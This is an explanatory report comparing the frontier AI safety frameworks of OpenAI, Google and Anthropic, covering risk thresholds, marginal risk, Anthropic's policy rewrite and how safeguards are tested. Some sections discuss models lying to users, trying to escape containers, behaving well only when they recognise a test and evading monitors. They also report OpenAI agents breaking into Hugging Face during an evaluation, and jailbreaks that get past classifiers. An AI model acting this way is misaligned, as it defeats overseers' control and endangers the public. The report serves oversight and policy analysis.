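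In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the rewritten policy. He also argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The new policy is more candid than OpenAI's in one respect, because it requires Anthropic to state openly that it is accepting a risk in exchange for a benefit. But this requirement doesn't limit how much risk the company can accept.

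### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice of bar can change a decision. Suppose 100 groups attempt a biological attack each year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model and a 1 percent chance with an unguarded model.

Expected attacks without the model: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year

Expected attacks with the unguarded model: 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year

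The unguarded model therefore adds 0.9 expected attacks a year. If the developer's safeguards stop 95 percent of that addition, the residual risk is:

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 a year

This is about one additional attack every 22 years. Now suppose that the framework has a tier boundary at 0.02 additional attacks a year, or one every 50 years. The safeguards would have to stop this share of the addition:

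1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 97.8 percent

The developer can't release the model with safeguards that stop 95 percent of the harm. Going from 95 to 97.8 percent means cutting the harm that gets through by more than half, from 5 percent to 2.2 percent.

Under a sufficiency judgement, the developer could release the same model at 95 percent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could find that the safeguards covered every plausible route to harm. Google could consider the remaining risk acceptable for a limited release, and Anthropic could decide that the model's medical benefits justified it. Each company could also refuse to release the model, and an outsider with all the figures couldn't show that either decision broke the rules.

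With a named standard, the result would depend on what the standard required. If it required filters of a certain design, the developer could release the model once they were installed, even if they stopped only 80 percent of the added risk instead of 95 percent and so left 0.18 additional attacks a year.

The tier boundary looks the strictest of the three, but it is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If 40 groups make an attempt each year, the same safeguards leave 0.018 additional attacks and the model passes. If 300 groups try, the safeguards leave 0.135, and the developer would need to stop about 99.3 percent of the additional attacks to pass. Nobody knows the number of attempts, so a company that wants to release the model could choose a low estimate and defend it.

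The success rates are just as uncertain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The number of people who could make a weapon differs ten-thousandfold between those two readings.

### Is "sufficient" circular?

OpenAI's framework requires a model that reaches High in biology to have misuse safeguards "meeting High standard", but its definition of that standard is circular. In an appendix, OpenAI writes that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm associated with misuse". It gives examples of safeguards and tests, but warns that they aren't a definitive list.

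The more detailed parts of the appendix have the same problem. One way to meet the standard is to show that monitors can stop users "within an acceptable time frame" and before those users cause "an unacceptable scale of harm", but OpenAI doesn't define either limit.

The critic concluded that the High standard "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger. The framework also doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, such as how sure it must be that no group of attackers will get through. Without this, the critic wrote, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

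OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the change differently, as "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The procedure did become more demanding, since staff must now link each safeguard to a particular route to harm and measure its effect. But the new procedure for gathering evidence doesn't settle how good the evidence has to be.

Mowshowitz thought the new rule was logically close to the old one. He argued that if OpenAI can show that a model won't cause severe harm as released, it has in effect reduced the risk to medium. He mainly doubted whether safeguards could reduce the risk that far for a model well above the threshold. If he is right, the rule's wording matters less than whether OpenAI admits when its safeguards are weak.

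Google's and Anthropic's rules are open to the same objection. Google asks whether a mitigation has "sufficiently reduced the risk to acceptable levels" without defining "sufficiently" or "acceptable". Anthropic asks the industry for "a strong argument" and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong. It would prefer that third parties, ideally backed by governments, decide which arguments are adequate.

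#### Why the companies avoid fixed requirements

The companies' main defence is that fixed lists of safeguards become outdated. Anthropic found that specifying controls for future models was "overly rigid", and now prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. Google may choose its safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, so that they suit the threats at that time. This is a serious point, because a list written in 2023 might well have left out the classifiers OpenAI now uses to examine a model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse. A fixed list could also lead a company to spend money on an outdated safeguard because the rules required it.

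The companies also can't yet measure residual risk precisely. In the calculation above, changing one guess about the number of attackers reversed the decision, so a company that published a figure of 0.045 would be claiming more precision than it had.

These are good reasons to avoid a rigid list of tools or a single exact estimate, but they don't explain why a company can't say in advance which results would make it refuse a release. OpenAI's staff already have to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't require the company to publish those thresholds before testing. If it did, outsiders could compare the results with the thresholds without anyone estimating the total number of attacks.

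Specific promises also make lapses easier to recognise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters didn't run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

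These exchanges lacked particular filters that Anthropic had promised and normally relied on. It isn't obvious that this broke the company's own rules, since the 2024 standard allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users. Outsiders could identify the gap only because Anthropic had made a specific promise and then disclosed the gap itself.

An outside reviewer can also test a sufficiency judgement if the company provides enough information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. That disagreement could have changed what Anthropic had to do under a framework that automatically requires stronger protections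 once a threshold is crossed. Because the judgement was about overall risk, Anthropic and METR could disagree about the threshold and still reach the same conclusion.

Some reviewers have had less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find weak reasoning in it but is unlikely to find evidence the company omitted.

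### Numerical limits on risk

A numerical risk threshold would replace "sufficient" with a figure, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

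The Seoul commitments of 2024 also allowed thresholds based on estimates of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all based their frameworks on capabilities, and none of the current versions sets a numerical limit on residual risk. OpenAI gives figures for how large a harm must be to count as severe, but no maximum acceptable likelihood of such a harm after mitigation.

Anthropic has moved away from numbers even in its testing rules. Its October 2024 revision removed both the sixfold safety buffer and a rule about using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated. A limit on residual risk would be harder to apply than either rule, because that risk depends on how attackers behave as well as on the model.

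A company could still publish a range and explain which assumptions matter most. In the illustrative calculation, the range would be 0.018 to 0.135 additional attacks a year, depending on the number of attempts. This would show that the safeguards might or might not meet a limit of 0.02, and that better intelligence about attackers could matter as much as a better filter.

With numerical limits, a company would also have to state how much harm it was accepting. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, a limit of 0.02 attacks a year would allow an average of 20 additional deaths a year. Regulators of other dangerous technologies make such choices on the public's behalf, but an AI company would find it hard to defend making one by itself. By referring to an "acceptable level" of risk, the company avoids naming a figure, even though any decision to release a dangerous model with imperfect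 safeguards implies one.

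## Counting only the risk a developer adds

To apply a limit on additional attacks, a developer has to decide what to compare its model with. If it compares the world with its model to one in which nobody has released anything similar, the difference is the model's absolute risk. It can instead use the world as it already is, with competitors' models in use, as the baseline. The difference is then the marginal risk, which can be small even for a dangerous model if attackers already have another one that is nearly as good.

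OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have rules that allow marginal risk to affect a decision. Anthropic also gave up its promise to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever its competitors did.

### How a rival's model can reverse a decision

In the invented example of a biological threat, an unguarded model raised the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to 1 a year. Safeguards that stopped 95 percent of the increase still left too much risk to meet a limit of 0.02. Now suppose that a rival has already released a slightly weaker model with hardly any safeguards, which has raised the expected number of attacks to 0.8 a year. If the developer released its own model unguarded, the total would still be 1, so the model would add only 0.2. With the same safeguards as before, it adds:

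(1 − 0.8) × 0.05 = 0.01 a year

The model now meets the limit, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. The total is 0.81 expected attacks a year, more than five times the 0.145 expected if the developer's guarded model were the only one available.

There is a reasonable case for releasing the model anyway. To meet the limit, the developer's safeguards would have to stop 97.8 percent of the added attacks if the rival's model did not exist, but only 90 percent if it did. Raising the figure from 90 to 97.8 percent would prevent about one attack every 14 years without the rival's model, but only one every 64 years with it. Stricter filters would also block more legitimate questions from biologists, while many of the attackers they turned away could use the rival's model.

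But this result depends on the rival remaining careless. Suppose the rival later adds safeguards that stop 95 percent of the 0.7 attacks a year that its model was causing. The baseline falls to:

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.135 a year

The developer's model, with its 95 percent safeguards, now adds:

(1 − 0.135) × 0.05 ≈ 0.043 a year

This is more than twice the limit. A model that passed the test on release would fail it later because a competitor had become safer. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore has to repeat the comparison after release and strengthen its safeguards when its rivals do.

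### What each company allows

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals count | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Google is assessing misuse risk or choosing a security level | Anthropic finds industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk |
| What can change | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area | Whether Google accepts the remaining risk, and how much security it applies | Whether Anthropic goes ahead despite the risk |
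| Minimum protection | More than the rival's | None stated for misuse; matching similar models can be enough for security | Anthropic's own plans |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement, with evidence | None specific to marginal risk | Extra analysis in the Risk Report |
| Extra approval | None stated | None stated | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for lowering safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may then reduce its own requirements in that capability area, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

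The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. In the example with the rival, lowering the safeguards from 97.8 to 90 percent would raise the total from about 0.804 to 0.82 attacks a year, a 2 percent increase that OpenAI could well consider not meaningful. Without the rival, the same change would raise the additional risk from 0.02 to 0.09. The requirement to be more protective than the rival adds little when the rival has almost no safeguards, because nearly any safeguards would meet it.

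OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this rule. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that decision. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival's model, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard.

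Safeguards can be expensive enough to tempt developers to count only the risk they add. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules may also change the marginal risk rule.

Google treats other public models as one factor among several. If another company's model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to increase risk materially. It doesn't have to confirm this rigorously, announce it or stay ahead of the other company, but it must still find the remaining risk acceptable overall.

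Google applies similar reasoning to theft. It may lower its recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, because a thief would gain little by stealing the model. Google also believes its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them.

Google has good reason to ignore rivals' models when it judges deployment safeguards against misalignment. A model that sabotages Google's own systems does the same damage whether or not another company's model is also misaligned. Rivals' models are relevant to misuse because an attacker can switch to whichever model is least protected.

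Anthropic allows itself to go ahead on the basis of marginal risk even when it considers the risk from the industry's models high. It must then describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk others have created.

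Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. Of the three rules, only this one requires approval from beyond management. But it applies only if Anthropic admits that the comparison with rivals played a major role.

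### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

Anthropic's argument for dropping its earlier promise to stop if it could not make its own models safe enough has six steps:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. Society should care about the total risk, so the value of a safeguard is the amount by which it lowers that total.
3. Some safeguards that more capable models will need are too demanding for one company to adopt without slowing down greatly or stopping.
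4. If one company stopped, others would continue with weaker protections.
5. Those developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
6. Stopping alone could therefore make the world less safe, so a company should not promise in advance to do it.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is more controversial because it ignores who causes the harm. Most people would hold a company responsible if its model helped to kill a thousand people, even if the attackers could have used a rival's model instead. A release may make little difference to total risk, but that doesn't settle whether the company is entitled to contribute to the harm.

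The evidence for the third step is mainly about security. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* cites RAND's finding that its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. The argument applies less well to existing safeguards, since Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost.

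The fourth step is the prediction that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity to overtake that rival. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, believes this. It is plausible, but Anthropic has since shown that a company can hold back without a binding promise or an agreement with competitors, when it paused the general release of new frontier models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

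The fifth step depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it. Every leading developer can believe this about itself. If they all reason this way, none of them stops, and the total risk is the same as if none had considered stopping. Outsiders also have trouble checking the claim, because they see only part of each company's safety work.

Even if all these steps are right, they don't require a company to drop its promise altogether. It could promise to stop unless a competitor with weaker protections was about to overtake it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy already had such an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cases in which another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's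 thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In those cases, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, and it said it would make a substantial effort to persuade the US government to act.

In an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund conclude that the main change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker protections for future models and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, the new rule requires less protection than the old one did.

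#### The pressure to deny danger

Anthropic had another reason to drop the promise that didn't depend on what competitors do. If reaching a threshold automatically requires a company to stop, the company has a strong incentive to find that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards would be good enough, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

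Williams and Freund see a similar problem with keeping the old promise and using its exception, because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it better to drop the promise openly. This is probably a stronger argument for version 3 than the prediction about competitors, because the incentive existed while Anthropic was assessing real models.

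The new policy reduces this pressure without removing it. Anthropic can now report a high risk without automatically having to stop, but it still has to justify continuing, and a low estimate of marginal risk makes that easier.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has adopted three commitments that depend on its competitors' behaviour. Two of them require it to delay a model.

Anthropic must delay if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" means past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Before continuing, Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Stopping alone should have the smallest downside at this point, because no competitor is close enough to overtake it. But the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant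 lead, and a delay shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and needed a year to make its models safe, it could resume before the work was finished.

Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. It can then continue only once its overall protection, as far as it can tell, matches or exceeds theirs.

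The remaining commitment concerns individual safeguards. If a competitor has introduced one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result. This commitment doesn't necessarily require a delay, but it could apply to today's models because it doesn't depend on the threshold for automated research.

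Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay applies if just one close competitor has weak safeguards, even if all the others have strong ones.

These commitments also depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors' unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little to tell whether a commitment applies. Karnofsky expects the commitments to have only small effects, good or bad, and sees them mainly as a signal of intent. But he thinks they could help prevent a race to the bottom if all the leading companies shared evidence about their safety.

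### If every developer points to another

When developers count only marginal risk, a risk they create together can be attributed to none of them. Suppose two companies have released equally capable models without safeguards, and either model alone would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to 1 a year. Withdrawing one model would leave the number at 1, because attackers would use the other, so both companies would have to act to bring it down. Each company could therefore say that its marginal risk was zero, although together they cause 0.9 expected attacks a year.

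The three companies have no common baseline for this calculation. OpenAI considers models from other developers that have crossed its thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. Google looks at publicly available models. Anthropic refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" but doesn't explain how it would decide which risks are unavoidable. A competitor may be unable to recall a model once its weights are public, but it could still add safeguards to a model that runs only on its own servers.

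OpenAI and Google also use different baselines for capability thresholds and for safeguards. Their thresholds largely ignore the help attackers could get from other modern chatbots, but their assessments of safeguards can count it. A model can therefore cross a threshold and still need weaker safeguards than it otherwise would, because another dangerous model is available.

Repeated comparisons like this can start a race to the bottom. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can cite it to justify weaker protection, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's rule slows this process because OpenAI must remain more protective than the company it cites. Google lets itself match the security of similar models, so companies that all followed this rule could stay at the same low level indefinitely.

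Williams and Freund also worry that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its Risk Reports or published safety goals. Karnofsky replies that he doesn't expect any frontier company to pause alone for long because of a voluntary policy, so admitting this gives up little protection. He also thinks that dropping the promise at the last moment, once it had become inconvenient, would have set a worse example. That is a fair point about timing, but a promise can influence a company before it has to decide whether to keep it. Karnofsky himself believes the old policy pushed Anthropic to build better defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have.

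### How people received the change

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3 was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. Admitting the danger in a Risk Report and defending the release there is unlikely to have the same effect. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments.

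Karnofsky is less convinced that a pause would work as a warning. When tests don't show clearly whether a model is dangerous, he expects a company that pauses alone to look alarmist and its competitors to benefit. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think he can define them well enough in advance to make a good binding rule.

Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that the company kept all its existing safeguards. They value the Risk Reports because these cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. They think it could have promised more without much risk to its position, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number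 of staff for its safety goals or requiring the Board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

The dispute later became more public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed nine complaints about the company, including the loss of the unilateral commitments. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued more generally that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

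On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a much harsher attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center's announcement specifically criticised the February change to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

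More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development. The signatures don't show how many of them object to the change in Anthropic's policy in particular.

"Quietly" is hard to justify for the February change, because Anthropic announced it in a detailed post that explained why it was giving up its unilateral commitments. The accusation of racing is more serious, because it challenges the belief that Anthropic makes the world safer by staying at the frontier. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Karnofsky wrote his defence of version 3 in February, and Williams and Freund published their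 analysis in March, so neither responds to the statement. Their arguments about honesty and incentives could justify dropping a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept, but they don't show that the company should be racing.

If Anthropic is right that no company can solve the problem alone, it has a strong reason to seek rules that bind every company. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own argument required. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Calvin objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but said the company had argued for a stronger version of California's frontier AI law than the one that passed.

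## Showing that safeguards and security are strong enough

Even a developer that counts only the risk it adds has to know how much harm its safeguards fail to prevent and how likely someone is to steal the model, because a thief can run it without the safeguards. Developers can test safeguards by attacking them and counting the failures. Security is harder to measure this way, so developers' security requirements mostly describe the attackers a company should be ready for or the practices it should follow.

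### Testing claims about malicious users

OpenAI's framework accepts three claims about misuse, and an appendix gives examples of safeguards and tests for each. OpenAI says many of the techniques need more research.

| Claim | Safeguards that could support it | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get dangerous help from the model | Refusal training, removal of dangerous knowledge, steering the model's internal activity as it answers | Attacks by experts and automated systems, public bounties, benchmarks, how often jailbreaks appear in real use |
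| Monitoring catches misuse in time | Classifiers that block requests and answers, human investigators, bans | How much misuse each monitor catches, how many of its alarms are correct, speed of human review, time taken to fix a new jailbreak |
| The people with access won't misuse it | Identity checks, usage limits, special rules for trusted users | Watching for abuse while gradually widening access |

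OpenAI suggests measuring how often attackers get past a model's refusals relative to the resources they use, because finding no jailbreak means little after ten hours of trying and much more after a thousand.

Monitoring needs two measurements because real attempts are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million conversations are attempts to build a weapon, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of innocent conversations:

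Correct alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Investigators would have to read all 10,000 or so alarms to find the 95 real cases, and if that takes a month, the monitor stops nobody. This is why OpenAI's list includes the speed of human review.

Refusals and monitoring also depend on each other. As another invented example, suppose that each attempt to get past a model's refusals has a 1 percent chance of working. Someone who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans users after 20 percent of their failed attempts, the chance of succeeding before a ban is much lower:

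0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8 percent

But if the same person can open ten accounts, the chance rises again, to about 39 percent. Testing only the model would miss this weakness, so OpenAI's tests for monitoring include whether red-teamers can create accounts without being noticed.

The claim about trustworthy users has the least evidence. OpenAI's only suggested test for it is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse, which works only if the monitoring is good.

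### Testing claims about a misaligned model

OpenAI accepts five claims about the safety of a model that might cause harm on its own. The simplest, which capability tests can support, is that the model can't carry out a long task without direction. But this claim will stop being true as models improve.

Two other claims are that the model reliably applies human values and that it follows instructions that rule out harm. Red-teamers test these claims in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, and staff review records of past use. OpenAI would count lying to please a user, or trying to escape a container, as evidence against such a claim. These checks can find bad behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

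The claim that overseers would catch a harmful action doesn't depend on trusting the model. OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or play one themselves, and check that the monitors catch nearly everything it does. If the monitors alert people instead of blocking the action, studies should show that those people understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. This is probably the best evidence on the list, though a model more capable than the red-teamers might find a method they didn't think of.

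The last claim is that the model lacks the access it would need to do damage. OpenAI proposes testing this by attacking the restrictions directly and by running "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break a weaker version of the company's controls. If it fails, the real controls are probably safe, and if it succeeds, the company gets a warning.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, which weakened the claim that safeguards and security are strong enough. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a combination of alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring.

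Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If isolation fails 5 percent of the time and monitoring misses 10 percent of harmful actions, both fail together 0.5 percent of the time, provided the failures are unrelated. If the skill that gets a model out of isolation also lets it hide from the monitor, both could fail together as much as 5 percent of the time. Testing each safeguard separately can't show whether the failures are related, so a company also has to test them together.

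### When Google requires a safety case

At a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case showing that safeguards have reduced the associated severe risks to an acceptable level. It requires this before external release for both misuse and automated AI research. For automated AI research, it also requires a safety case before high-risk internal use, such as letting the model build security systems.

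To make the case for a biological threshold, a developer might begin with tests showing that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks. The developer would use these results to argue that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, add evidence about how often people attempt such misuse, and conclude that the release raises the likelihood of an attack by an acceptably small amount. Google expects to rely on expert estimates for some of the figures. This format lets readers see which steps depend on tests and which on guesses.

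For automated research, Google would judge the safeguards relative to the model's capabilities. A monitor that reliably catches one model's misbehavior may miss it in a more capable successor, so a developer can't simply reuse the earlier model's safety case.

If Google materially changes a safety case after release, the case goes back to the internal body that approves releases. The framework doesn't require Google to publish the case or have outsiders review it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below every Critical level, so the framework didn't require a safety case for it.

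### Anthropic's classifiers in use

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards depend heavily on classifiers. The company prepared these safeguards before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's most recent model before Claude Opus 4, had not required them.

The design Anthropic described in October 2024 combines fast classifiers that act during a conversation with slower ones that check it afterwards. In the slower check, a small model might scan everything and pass suspicious conversations to a larger one. When staff discover a new jailbreak, they retrain the classifiers to recognise it. Until they can do so, they can adjust the model's instructions.

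Anthropic is most concerned about "universal jailbreaks", which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. By this standard, which is looser than blocking every harmful answer, a tester who obtains one harmful answer has not defeated the system. The standard suits a threat model in which a novice needs help with many steps much better than one in which an expert is missing one fact.

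Anthropic's current policy promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, the Constitutional Classifiers. This rules out a decline in robustness but doesn't limit the risk, because the same failure rate does more harm if a new model gives better instructions than an old one.

#### False alarms and known jailbreaks

Classifiers also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. The company kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that can be used for both medicine and weapons.

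Such a large cut suggests that Anthropic thought most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. It doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through, which testers could find out only by running the same attacks against the old and new settings. By September, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research with possible uses in weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). The safeguards had therefore changed twice in about five weeks, so a test result applies only to the settings in force when the test was run.

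Block rates need to be interpreted with similar care. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Fable 5 stopped one jailbreak technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls. But the figure measures how well Anthropic fixed a weakness it already knew about, and gives little information about techniques that nobody has reported.

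Real attempts at misuse are also evidence. WDBO reported that Anthropic had caught unnamed actors, between December 2025 and August 2026, seeking Claude's help with biology that might have contributed to a weapon. One request was for help in making a virus more harmful. These cases show that the threat is real and that Anthropic catches some attempts, but not what share it catches, because the company has no count of those it missed.

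#### Eleven months without the filters

For a period, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a setting meant only for internal use, which had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Attacking the classifiers would not have found this failure, because they could have passed every test and still not protected this traffic.

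The other safeguards were weak in the same place. Outside vendors vetted the people with access, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. Monitoring and limits on access were supposed to back each other up, but here both were missing or unreliable.

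Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. That left 62 among 133 million exchanges, so large-scale misuse seems unlikely. But this check also relied on a model to recognise dangerous biology, and its error rate matters a great deal when there are so few real cases.

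According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap, though to no higher than "low". The revision was sensible because the earlier estimate had assumed protections that weren't fully in place.

#### What the companies promise to publish

The three companies make different promises about showing their results. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will publish information about its safeguards, though it may summarise or redact it. It may also arrange for outsiders to attack the safeguards if good testers are available. Anthropic must describe its safeguards and discuss their effectiveness in each Risk Report, and the next report must cover any noteworthy changes or lapses.

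Google promises less. It aims to share relevant information with governments, which may include test results, if a model has reached a Critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It doesn't promise to publish how well its safeguards perform.

The frameworks don't set a common test for biological safeguards. One company might report how often its model refuses obviously harmful requests and another how many expert attacks succeed, so readers couldn't use the two figures to tell whose model was better protected. Meta's pass marks for its set of risky biology prompts are weak, but outsiders can compare them with the published results.

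### Which thieves the security should stop

RAND's scale for the security of model weights has five levels, each defined by the most capable attackers it should stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Where the companies recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Google uses it as the basis for its own level 2+ |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | Google, for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
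| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Google, for models that automate its AI research; Anthropic, for the whole industry, for new weapons and automated research |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | – |

Google adopts the goals of these levels but not RAND's specific lists of measures. It also relies on the levels to stop a model from stealing its own weights, although it acknowledges that RAND did not design them for that.

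#### Google's level 2+

Google recommends level 2+ for all three of its misuse thresholds (weapons, cyberattack and manipulation). It introduced this level in version 3.1 to add protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks, staff dedicated to watching for insider threats, and exercises in which testers imitate skilled hacking groups.

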